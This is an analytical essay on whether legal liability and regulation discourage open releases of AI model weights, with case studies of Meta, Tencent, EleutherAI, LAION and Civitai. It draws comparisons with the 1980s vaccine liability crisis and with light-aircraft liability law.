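Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which broke the news, reported that Meta objected to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. In May Meta announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it sent Europeans more than two billion notices explaining how to opt out. In June regulators ordered it to pause, and privacy authorities then sent it dozens of questions. A Meta representative complained that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law.

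Meta then wrote the exclusion into its terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. The April 2025 use policy for Llama 4 grants no rights in the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The programmer Nils Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the Llama 3.2 pages on Hugging Face also blocked downloads from the EU.

The exclusion is narrower than Meta's announcement suggested. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the multimodal models, sell it to Europeans and employ developers in a European office to work on it, but a startup based in Berlin may not use the models at all. Someone who lives in Paris and works directly for an American company may use them at work but not for a personal project.

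### Which law explains it

Liability is unlikely to explain why Meta excluded the EU. In July 2024 the EU's strict product liability rules were still those of 1985. The United Kingdom had kept its own version of them after leaving the EU, yet Meta planned to release the model to British users. It also released the model in the United States, where juries can award punitive damages. American companies could sell products containing the model to Europeans, so the exclusion did little to reduce the number of Europeans the model might injure.

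The AI Act is a more plausible cause. IO+ inferred in *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) that Meta wanted to avoid the Act's transparency requirements, which would begin to apply to new general-purpose models that August. Blocking downloads might have helped Meta do this, because Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) lists uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as one way of placing it on the European market.

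The models Meta withheld from Europe are not the ones a company would withhold to avoid the AI Act. Meta let Europeans download Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. It withheld the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, the smaller of which has 11 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the model it released.

Privacy law best explains Meta's refusal to release multimodal Llama models in the EU. Meta's model card for Llama 4, as summarised by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reports that Meta had also paused generative AI tools in Brazil over data protection. Britain is consistent with this explanation because, although its privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR, Meta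 said it did not face the same uncertainty about how British regulators would apply it.

Meta's later behaviour also suggests that privacy concerns lay behind its exclusion of EU developers. It resumed training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after discussions with the Irish regulator. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that in July 2026 Meta stopped barring EU developers from using multimodal models through its API. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as available under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. The AI Office had gained its power to fine developers eight days before the release. Meta thus relaxed its exclusion as its privacy dispute eased, even though breaching the AI Act had become riskier.

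Privacy does not fully explain Meta's decision, since Facebook posts contain plenty of text and Meta kept offering Europeans its text-only models. In *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now*, The Decoder suspected that Meta and Apple, which was also withholding AI features, were trying to pressure the EU into changing its rules. That may well have been part of the motive. I have seen no statement by Meta that it feared damages or copyright claims over these models.

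### Tencent's three exclusions

Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator released in September 2025, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Anyone who uses the model or its output there does so without permission. Tencent (2025) gives no reason for the exclusion in the licence.

The exclusion predates the laws that people usually blame for it. *Hunyuan License?*, a post by Arunderan on a forum for users of image-generation software, quotes the licence for HunyuanVideo, released on 3 December 2024, which has the same exclusion of the EU, Britain and South Korea. At that time the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were eight months away, South Korea's parliament had not passed its AI Basic Act, and Britain had no general AI law. Tencent may have been preparing for rules it expected. Tencent Cloud tells customers of its AI services to comply with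 the EU's Act and South Korea's, but that does not explain why Tencent excluded Britain.

All three excluded places had strict privacy laws and strict product liability in 2024, but so did others that Tencent included, such as Japan. Tencent also included the United States, where a foreign company has more reason to fear a large damages award than almost anywhere else. Separate terms in the licence disclaim all liability, including product liability, and require users to defend Tencent against third-party claims. These terms apply to every licensee, so Tencent's lawyers had certainly thought about damages, but they did not use the territorial exclusions to avoid them.

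The most likely cause is some combination of privacy and AI regulation, though this is a guess without a statement from Tencent. Arunderan, who lives in the EU, wanted to know whether it was legal to post videos made with the model on YouTube. He or she had heard a rumour that a well-known creator had taken one down.

### Counting open releases

No single count covers open releases from 2023 to 2026, and the available counts measure different things. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 149 new foundation models in 2023, of which 65.7% were open, up from 44.4% the year before. American organisations produced 109 of the 149 models and Chinese organisations 20. Companies produced 108 and universities 28. The figures by country and developer type include closed models, so they only roughly show who was releasing weights.

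Later counts rely mostly on Hugging Face. The site passed a million public models in late September 2024, a few days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and had more than two million by early 2026. Most are derivative models, and about half have fewer than 200 downloads.

Download counts better show which releases people use. Shayne Longpre, Christopher Akiki and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models took about 17% of downloads and American companies' models just under 16%. In a spring 2026 review, Hugging Face put companies' share at roughly 37% in 2025, down from about 70% before 2022, while the share of individuals and other unaffiliated developers rose from 17% to 39%. Many of those individuals compress or adapt company-trained models, so their output depends on what companies release.

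The best-known models trained from scratch show who kept releasing.

| Releaser | 2023 to September 2024 | October 2024 to July 2025 | August 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and nonprofits | Pythia (EleutherAI, US); OLMo (Allen Institute for AI, US) | OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI, US) | Apertus (Swiss universities); OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, US) |
| Startups | Mistral 7B (France) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Mistral Large 4 (France) |
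| Large companies | Llama 2 and 3 (Meta, US); Qwen2 (Alibaba, China) | Llama 4 (Meta, US); Qwen3 (Alibaba, China) | gpt-oss (OpenAI, US); Muse Spark Open (Meta, US) |

Engler thought in 2022 that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, might be turning away from language models. The institute has since published several generations of them, including their weights, training data and code.

### Did any law interrupt the releases?

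None of these figures shows a fall around the time of SB 1047. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while the bill was before the California Assembly, and uploads to Hugging Face kept growing. This is weak evidence against the chilling-effect objection, because the bill covered no model then public, and developers planning larger models could wait to see whether Governor Newsom signed it.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and three months later Meta launched its most advanced model without releasing the weights. The timing doesn't show that Meta was responding to the law. SB 53 applies to closed frontier models too, so keeping the weights private would not have excused Meta from its duties.

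The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, three days later. In September, a group of Swiss universities and a national computing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters that they had designed to comply with the Act. So at least one academic group could meet the requirements and still publish its weights, training data and code, though it had a national supercomputer, which most university groups lack.

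The start of enforcement in August 2026 did not stop Meta from releasing Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open either. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) connects these releases to the Act's exemption for open-source models. That is plausible for Muse Glimmer, but less so for Muse Spark Open, because its licence has commercial restrictions and the model may be large enough to pose systemic risk, which would disqualify it from the exemption.

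All three laws are forms of regulation. No law that clearly increases open releasers' liability for downstream harm has yet taken effect. The closest is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which had not begun to apply by early December 2026. Developers have so far kept releasing models under existing liability law and new regulation, but this record cannot show how they would respond to a law like the AI LEAD Act.

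### Meta closes its best model, then opens it

Meta is the company that opponents of SB 1047 most feared would withdraw from open release, and for a time it did. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026), though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

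Safety was probably not the only reason. The radio station WDEZ's news site attributed the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4. Meta also had a commercial motive. Nolan (2026) notes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that open release had won Meta influence among developers while its rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

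In August 2026 Meta changed course again, releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that he also listed what was holding American developers back, and wanted fewer barriers to using data and to distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. These complaints concern copyright and contract terms, and have little to do with liability for what others do with a model.

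The larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and concluded that the model met the thresholds in its own risk framework. Many developers can use the model free of charge, but the licence includes some commercial terms.

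Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company does not generally open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta has also promised its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases.

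American liability law changed little between April and October 2026, while Meta went from releasing no Muse weights to releasing 816 billion parameters. Changes in the law therefore cannot explain the reversal. A constant risk of lawsuits might still have made Meta more cautious throughout, and "security" could cover a fear of being sued after a disaster, but competition explains the timing much better.

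### OpenAI and the fear of distillation

OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-2 language model in stages during 2019, saying it was worried about misuse, and then published no language model weights for almost six years. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

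OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. Altman explained the second delay by saying that the company needed to run more safety tests and could not take the weights back after release. Its researchers then fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk.

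OpenAI's tests are roughly what a court would want to see from a careful developer, and they are similar to the evidence SB 1047 would have demanded. No statute required OpenAI to run them. The delay is hard to attribute to one cause, because fear of harming people, fear of embarrassment and fear of lawsuits would each have led OpenAI to run the same tests.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) argues that leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed partly for fear of distillation, in which competitors use a model to train cheaper imitations. Competitors can also distill a model through an API by collecting its answers, but the developer can then detect the traffic and close the account. The paper proposes that laboratories release open models on a regular schedule in return for protection from antitrust law. If the paper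 is right about the motive, protecting these companies from suits over downstream harm would not by itself persuade them to release much more.

### Copyright suits and training data

Most of the public record is about large companies, because journalists report on their decisions. The objection is mainly about smaller groups, and the best evidence on them concerns copyright.

Copyright suits are a much better comparison than the AI Act because the plaintiffs want damages. American courts can award at least $750 per registered work in an ordinary infringement case, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum, a dataset with 100,000 registered books could cost its publisher $75 million.

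EleutherAI has been sued over training data it released. In 2020 it published the Pile, a large collection of training text that included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. A Danish anti-piracy group got Books3 removed from its main host in August 2023. That October, Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and several other authors sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, though they later dropped EleutherAI from the case.

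EleutherAI, a small nonprofit, kept releasing models and data, though the threat of damages changed what it released and presumably made a good deal of work for it. In June 2025, it and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text, and two language models trained on it. The models performed about as well as older ones of similar size trained on unlicensed text.

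When the dataset came out, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, wrote that copyright suits had drastically reduced what companies disclosed about their training data but had not much changed where they got it. Researchers at some companies had told EleutherAI that lawsuits kept them from publishing work that dealt closely with data.

This is some of the most direct testimony that liability has made AI developers less open. It is second-hand, though, and comes from an organisation that campaigns for openness. It also concerns company researchers, who must satisfy their employers' lawyers, so it is weak evidence about hobbyists. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100, also supports the claim, since the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the index's criteria changed between the two years, and companies also had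 commercial reasons for secrecy.

Lawsuits could explain why developers stopped publishing lists of their training data. Authors can use such a list to decide whether to sue and as much of their evidence, whereas the weights reveal far less about which books a model has learned from. Developers could therefore reduce their legal risk by publishing the weights and hiding the data. Liability for downstream harm might encourage similar secrecy. A developer who worried that a victim's lawyer would quote its safety tests might keep the results private or run fewer tests while still publishing weights, and a count of releases would not show either change.

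Being sued over an open-weight model does not necessarily stop a company from releasing more. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the startup behind Stable Diffusion, in London and the United States in early 2023. Stability AI released several more image models while the cases were pending. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected most of what remained of Getty's claim there. Stability AI could pay its lawyers with investors' money, which a university group would not have.

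### A withdrawn dataset

LAION withdrew its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, in December 2023 after researchers at Stanford found that it linked to over a thousand images of child sexual abuse. The dataset consisted of links to more than five billion captioned images. LAION worked with child-protection organisations to remove the links to abuse images and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

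LAION took down a harmful dataset that was probably illegal to share, repaired it and put it back. Supporters of liability hope the threat of legal consequences will have this effect, so counting it as chilling would be a mistake. The relevant threat was also criminal law rather than damages. Researchers did lose lawful use of the rest of the dataset for about eight months.

### Civitai leaves the United Kingdom

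Civitai is an American website where individuals share image models, most of them fine-tuned versions of models such as Stable Diffusion. It blocked British visitors on 24 July 2025, the day before the child-protection duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. The company told users that the Act's legal and technical demands were too heavy for a small team. Fines under the Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and managers can face prosecution in some cases.

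Civitai's exit is the clearest case so far of a small distributor of open models leaving a market. The company cited the law as its reason, left just before the deadline and stayed open elsewhere, so there is little doubt that the law caused the exit. The case supports the premise that small organisations may be unable to bear a legal burden that large ones can. Hugging Face, a much bigger company, did not leave.

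Civitai's case is weaker evidence about liability. The regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act with fines, and Civitai said it could not afford to comply. Civitai also hosts user uploads, many of them pornographic, and has duties about what users upload and who sees it. A group that posts one language model has no such uploads to manage. Civitai already had little room for new costs because it had lost its card payment processor over explicit content in May 2025, even after tightening its content rules in April.

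Individual British model-makers lost the most, though none of them had decided to stop releasing models. They could move to another site, but they would lose the audience they had on Civitai. If hosts faced damages for the models they carry, many hobbyists might lose their audience in the same way, whatever their own attitude to risk.

### Models that never appear

Suppose 40 university groups train language models from scratch and the fear of lawsuits stops ten of them. Hugging Face would have perhaps ten fewer models out of two million, too small a change to notice in the total. A reader of the table above might also miss the loss, since the other 30 groups would supply enough examples to fill it.

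The ten groups would have little reason to announce their decisions. Some would offer the model through an API or share it privately with colleagues. Others would never train it, because a lawyer or funder had objected during planning. A small group that abandons a model before writing the paper leaves no public record. Large companies are more likely to leave one. In 2023 Meta published a paper on Voicebox, a model that can imitate a person's voice, and said it was withholding the model and code because of the risk of misuse.

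Surveys could help show whether liability has made small releasers withhold models, but there seems to be no large one that asks them. Developers who oppose a bill have a reason to exaggerate its effect on them, and someone who ran out of money may prefer to blame legal risk. Asking about a particular model and the date of the decision would produce better answers than asking whether people worry about liability in general.

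University records would be better still. Many universities require researchers to get approval before they publish software or license it to others, and the offices that handle these requests keep the correspondence. A researcher could compare requests to publish model weights before and after a new liability law, count the refusals, and read the reasons lawyers gave at the time.

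## Childhood vaccines in the 1980s

Nobody can count the models that developers never released, but there is a public record of vaccine makers withdrawing from the American market in the 1980s. The disputed vaccine, DTP, protected children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). After a surge of lawsuits, two of the three American companies selling it had withdrawn by the end of 1984.

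### Vaccine law before the suits

The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) explains that, in principle, a vaccine maker was not liable for unavoidable side effects if it had made the vaccine properly and adequately warned of the risks.

Courts did not always apply the rule that way. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held Wyeth liable to a girl who had developed polio after a vaccination at a Texas clinic, although experts had testified that she had probably caught it naturally. Wyeth had put a warning in the package and shipped the vaccine to the state health department, but the court held that it also had to make sure the warning reached parents. A group that publishes warnings with its model weights could face a similar argument if a company builds the model into a product and leaves the warnings out.

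### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 swine flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one person died. Federal officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and planned to vaccinate nearly the whole country. The manufacturers could not get insurance at a price they would accept and refused to carry the risk themselves, largely because there was so little time for safety testing. In August Congress made the federal government the only defendant in any suit, with a right to recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer, and production went ahead.

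More than 45 million people took the vaccine. It appeared to give about one in 100,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, though a later study halved that estimate. The government agreed to compensate people who developed the syndrome within ten weeks of vaccination, without making them prove negligence. According to the National Research Council, the government had paid more than $73 million by the mid-1980s, or about $1.60 per person vaccinated. An insurer charging $2 a dose would have covered those payments, but nobody could have known that in 1976. Juries might also have awarded more than the judges who decided these cases.

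The government won almost every case it contested, but one woman won $324,000 even though doctors had diagnosed the syndrome six months after her vaccination. In two other cases, appeals courts found the consent form inadequate, although it included a warning of "severe or potentially fatal reactions". A company's lawyer could not have told from those decisions what warning would be enough.

### The DTP suits and the shortage

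Parents blamed the pertussis part of DTP for their children's disabilities and developmental delays. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) says that the vaccine caused more fever and pain than its modern replacement, but that the suits did not show it to be unsafe.

The figures below come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), a National Academies report and the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry trade newsletter. The 1982 price is an estimate, calculated from a congressman's remark during the shortage that the price had risen 2,000% in two years.

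| | Before the exits | Mid-1980s | After the 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits against DTP makers | Nine from 1978 to 1981 | More than 200 a year | Fewer, according to Lederle |
| Companies selling DTP nationally | Three | One, for a time | Two in early 1993 |
| Price per dose | About 13 cents in 1982 | $2.80 in 1984, $11.40 in 1986 | $5.41, plus $4.56 tax |

Plaintiffs in the DTP suits of 1984 claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales. Lederle, the company that stayed in the market, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

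Manufacturers had actually paid far less. Four of them told the National Research Council in spring 1984 that over the previous decade they had spent $2 million on settlements and about $1.8 million on lawyers for all their vaccines together. But 166 suits were still pending, and about 65 more were filed in the following year. Some of the few that settled cost an average of $1 million each. Settling all of the roughly 230 suits at that price would have cost more than three years of DTP sales at 1984 prices. Many states also let an injured child wait until adulthood to sue, so a company could be sued over a dose for 20 years after it was given.

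Two verdicts in the spring of 1984 added to the alarm. An Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million against Lederle after the plaintiff argued that the company could have sold a safer pertussis vaccine. A Kansas jury awarded $10 million over Lederle's polio vaccine, including $8 million in punitive damages. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) objected that both verdicts rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different. Lederle appealed both verdicts.

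The Pink Sheet reports that Wyeth and Connaught, the two companies that withdrew, were still making vaccine to fulfil existing government and hospital contracts, and that Wyeth was selling vaccine at cost to Lederle, which marketed it to everyone else. Wyeth could evidently still make DTP but no longer wanted to sell it on the open market.

Because one company supplied most of the country's vaccine, a small problem was enough to cause a shortage. Late in 1984, during peak demand, two batches of Lederle's vaccine failed the company's own quality checks. Lederle's president told Congress that the company had spent $5 million on extra equipment to meet the need.

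### The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986

Congress responded by moving most claims out of the ordinary courts. As the U.S. Supreme Court describes it, the scheme works as follows.

1. Anyone seeking more than $1,000 for a vaccine injury must first file a petition in the Court of Federal Claims. The opposing party is the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer.
2. A special master, an official who decides claims informally, normally has 240 days to rule. An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the government must pay unless it can prove that something else was the cause. For other injuries, the family must prove that the vaccine was the cause. No family has to show that the vaccine was defective.
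3. A fund pays for medical care, special education, lost earnings and pain and suffering, with $250,000 for a death. It also pays lawyers' fees, even for losing claims that were not frivolous. The money comes from a tax on each dose, which was $4.56 for DTP in the early years.
4. The family can accept the result or reject it and sue the manufacturer. Such suits face strict limits. A manufacturer that followed federal rules on warnings is generally safe from claims about warnings, and punitive damages require a breach of regulations, fraud or similar misconduct. Nor is a manufacturer liable for "unavoidable" side effects of a vaccine that it made properly and sold with proper warnings.

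The Supreme Court considered the meaning of "unavoidable" in *Bruesewitz*. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP dose in 1992. The special master rejected her parents' claim, though they received $126,800 for legal costs. They then sued over the design of Lederle's vaccine. In 2011 the Court ruled 6–2 that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design caused its side effects. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different vaccine could always have avoided a side effect, so "unavoidable" had to mean unavoidable with the design the company actually used.

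Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, would have allowed suits where a feasible design could have prevented the injury without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Her test resembles the alternative-design test in the AI LEAD Act. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), argued that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act was ambiguous and that the majority had imposed its own policy view because it distrusted state courts.

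### Did liability cause the exits?

The timing suggests that it did. Suits multiplied, two companies withdrew, and the third began charging customers for the risk. At a Senate hearing reported by the Pink Sheet, Lederle's president said the company had halved its liability surcharge to $2.62 a dose when the compensation fund began in January 1988. The surcharge had therefore been $5.24, about 26 times the 20 cents that a dose cost Lederle to make in 1984.

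But vaccine makers were leaving the American market for other reasons too. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, studied a century of exits and noted that the number of licensed manufacturers fell from 26 in 1967 to 12 in 2002. A vaccine factory is expensive to build and maintain, while an extra dose costs little. Rival sellers of similar vaccines therefore cut prices until most can no longer recover their fixed costs. Danzon and Pereira found that companies were more likely to drop a vaccine when they had more competitors, and that sole suppliers were less likely to leave.

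Many people have blamed public purchasing for low margins. In the 1980s the federal government bought around 30–40% of DTP vaccine, all from the lowest bidder. Danzon and Pereira found no significant effect of public purchasing on exits, perhaps because it raised sales while lowering prices. They found more exits after the mid-1960s, when strict liability spread, but safety regulation and public purchasing grew at the same time, so they could not separate the effects of the three.

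Regulation contributed to one earlier exit from the market. Eli Lilly marketed a pertussis vaccine until 1975, then sold the rights to Wyeth after a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) panel questioned whether the vaccine worked. Wyeth never obtained a licence to make it. The plaintiff in the Idaho case later cited this vaccine as the safer product that Lederle should have sold.

Liability probably determined when Wyeth and Connaught left the market in 1984, but the market might not have supported three sellers for much longer anyway. In 1982 the vaccine had sold for less than the 20 cents it cost to make in 1984, so even one lost case could have wiped out years of profit. Low margins therefore help explain why the companies had so little reason to stay and fight lawsuits, though they do not explain the 1984 departures well, since Lederle was charging $2.80 for the vaccine that year.

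The economist Richard Manning treated the episode as a question about tort law in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994). Prices appear to have risen and fallen with the lawsuits. A Lederle executive quoted by the Pink Sheet said the company had cut its DTP price four times because federal suits had declined and the compensation programme existed. Lederle had an interest in saying so, since it wanted to keep the programme. Prices may also have risen partly because Lederle was almost the only seller, and later fallen partly because competition returned.

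### Supply and investment after the Act

Connaught was again selling DTP nationally by early 1993, according to the National Academies, while Massachusetts and Michigan made their own for local use. The Act may have helped, but Connaught had never entirely stopped making the vaccine. Wyeth returned by buying Lederle in 1994. Manufacturers did not return more broadly. In 2011 Danzon and Pereira reported that five of the eight recommended childhood vaccines had only one American supplier.

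The Act seems to have done more for new products. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, examined three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the compensation fund, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccination. She compared the diseases these policies affected with diseases they did not. The policies were associated with about 1.2 additional clinical trials a year for each affected disease, on a base of about 0.5.

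That average combines all three policies, and two of them worked by increasing sales. Her counts for individual diseases are better evidence about liability. Companies began two trials of pertussis vaccines between 1983 and 1987, then 14 in the next three years. The number of trials of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines hardly changed, although the fund covered those too. This is what one would expect if lawsuits had been holding back pertussis research in particular, though progress on a less irritating pertussis vaccine might explain some of the increase.

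Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patent applications. Companies seem to have moved ahead with projects they already had, at least at first. She thought most of the investment prompted by the fund was probably wasteful, because three of the four groups of diseases it covered already had very good vaccines. The waste was small compared with the value of keeping childhood vaccines available.

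The fund still operates, and CBS News covered it in *Vaccine court* in July 2026. That October, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, launched an initiative on vaccine injuries. *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein) described it as his latest step to reshape immunization policy. The initiative includes a research clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). None of these measures changes who can sue a manufacturer, and manufacturers seem not to have responded publicly so far. However, more reports of injuries could lead to pressure to expand the table.

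### Vaccines and open models

Vaccine makers and open releasers both create benefits that nobody pays them for. A vaccinated child also protects unvaccinated neighbours, and Finkelstein estimated that vaccinating infants against hepatitis B was worth about $7 billion a year to society, while adding $518 million to manufacturers' expected annual revenue. A university that gives a model away captures even less, and it can't add $5.24 to its price, as Lederle did, because it doesn't charge one. However, economists can estimate how many illnesses a vaccine prevents, and nobody has a comparable figure for most open models.

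Compensation is much harder to arrange for open models. A vaccinated child has a medical record showing the product and the date, and officials can list the injuries that might follow. Even so, courts struggled to decide which illnesses the swine flu vaccine had caused. The victim of a cyberattack often cannot identify the model used and, unlike a patient, did not choose to take a risk for personal benefit. A fund for such victims would also need another source of money, since the tax on each vaccine dose has no obvious equivalent when people copy weights for free.

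Congress could limit suits against vaccine makers partly because the FDA had already approved their products. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that liability raises prices without making products safer where the agency demands more safety than companies would provide under the threat of lawsuits. Most open models are released without a regulator's review, so giving the people who release them the same protection would remove one of the main legal reasons to test a model first. Congress could require approval in exchange for the protection, but the cost of approval might stop a university group from releasing its model at all.

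## Light aircraft and the 1994 liability limit

American makers of light aircraft, like the vaccine makers, blamed lawsuits when they cut production in the 1980s. They were more like open releasers than the vaccine makers were, because many of the suits concerned products that other people had owned, repaired and operated for decades.

### Suits over old planes

Cessna and Piper had built planes since 1927 and Beech since 1932. Until 1994, no federal law limited how old a plane could be when somebody sued its manufacturer, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Mechanics at local airports, not the manufacturers, did nearly all the maintenance. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez 2005) mentions a suit against Cessna over a 47-year-old plane.

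California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and courts in other states followed. Pilot error caused most light-aircraft crashes, but the manufacturer was often the defendant with the most money. In *Bybee v. Cessna*, a pilot overloaded a two-seat training plane and crashed it into a building, severely injuring a small boy who was riding without a seat or belt. The pilot, who had not told his insurer about the accident, failed to pay a $750,000 judgment. The court ordered Cessna to pay $1 million. Manufacturers publicised the case when they lobbied for reform.

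GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, cites an industry-commissioned study in which the companies' total payments for claims and legal costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. A House committee gave similar amounts but dated them 1978 and 1992, so it is unclear how fast the costs grew.

Manufacturers paid heavily even when their planes were not at fault. Beech reviewed 203 crashes over four years, and government investigators had blamed none of them on its design or manufacturing. The crashes still cost Beech an average of $530,000 each, more than $100 million in total. Insurance also became hard to buy. By 1987 Piper had no outside liability cover, while Cessna bore the first $50 million of its losses each year and Beech the first $100 million.

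American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. In 1986, Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes, the small propeller planes that most private pilots fly. Its chairman called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the "sole reason" for the decision. Beech closed most of its single-engine piston lines around the same time, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

### The liability cost of a new plane

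In 1987 the three companies put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, explain how the companies reached such figures. A company with 100,000 planes in service might pay $20 million a year for liability insurance and build 200 planes, which works out to $100,000 per new plane. But almost all of that money covers planes the company has already sold, and it would owe the money even if it built nothing. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits during the eight years when it made no piston-engine planes.

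Stopping production could therefore save a company only the liability that new planes would add. The industry's $210 million in 1986 comes to about $1,050 per aircraft per year across a fleet of roughly 200,000. At that rate, a plane that flew for 30 years would add $31,500. The estimate is crude because the total includes jets and parts makers, but it is well below $100,000. It is still a large addition to the price of a new single-engine plane, which averaged nearly $112,000 in 1990.

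### Recession, fuel and used planes

Most of the fall in shipments came before Cessna closed its piston lines. According to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), the industry delivered nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 and about 2,500 in 1985. Fuel prices jumped in 1979, banks' prime lending rate reached 19% in 1981, and a deep recession followed. Congress also repealed a tax credit that had made planes cheaper for businesses.

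Tarry and Truitt argue that manufacturers had built too many planes in the late 1970s. Dealers bought planes hoping that inflation would raise their resale value. Flight schools ordered more because veterans were rushing to use training benefits they expected to lose. A light plane can fly for 30 years or more, so buyers in the 1980s could choose from a large stock of cheaper used ones. Others built planes from kits, and from 1989 to 1992 kit planes outnumbered factory-built ones among new single-engine registrations.

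The industry had a similar slump before, when production fell from nearly 16,000 aircraft in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970. It recovered from that one within a few years, but shipments stayed low through most of the 1980s even though the economy was growing again. Recession and fuel prices therefore cannot explain the whole decline. The stock of used planes and liability might each explain why it lasted so long.

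John Baker, president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), wrote in 1988 that liability judgments were "merely a symptom". He blamed the manufacturers' bad business decisions and "some lousy products". AOPA later campaigned for the liability limit.

Cessna and Beech kept making business jets, and the industry's total revenue rose while sales of small planes collapsed. Professional pilots usually fly these jets and crash less often, so jets lead to fewer lawsuits. Jets also bring in more profit per aircraft, which would have made them attractive to manufacturers without any change in the law.

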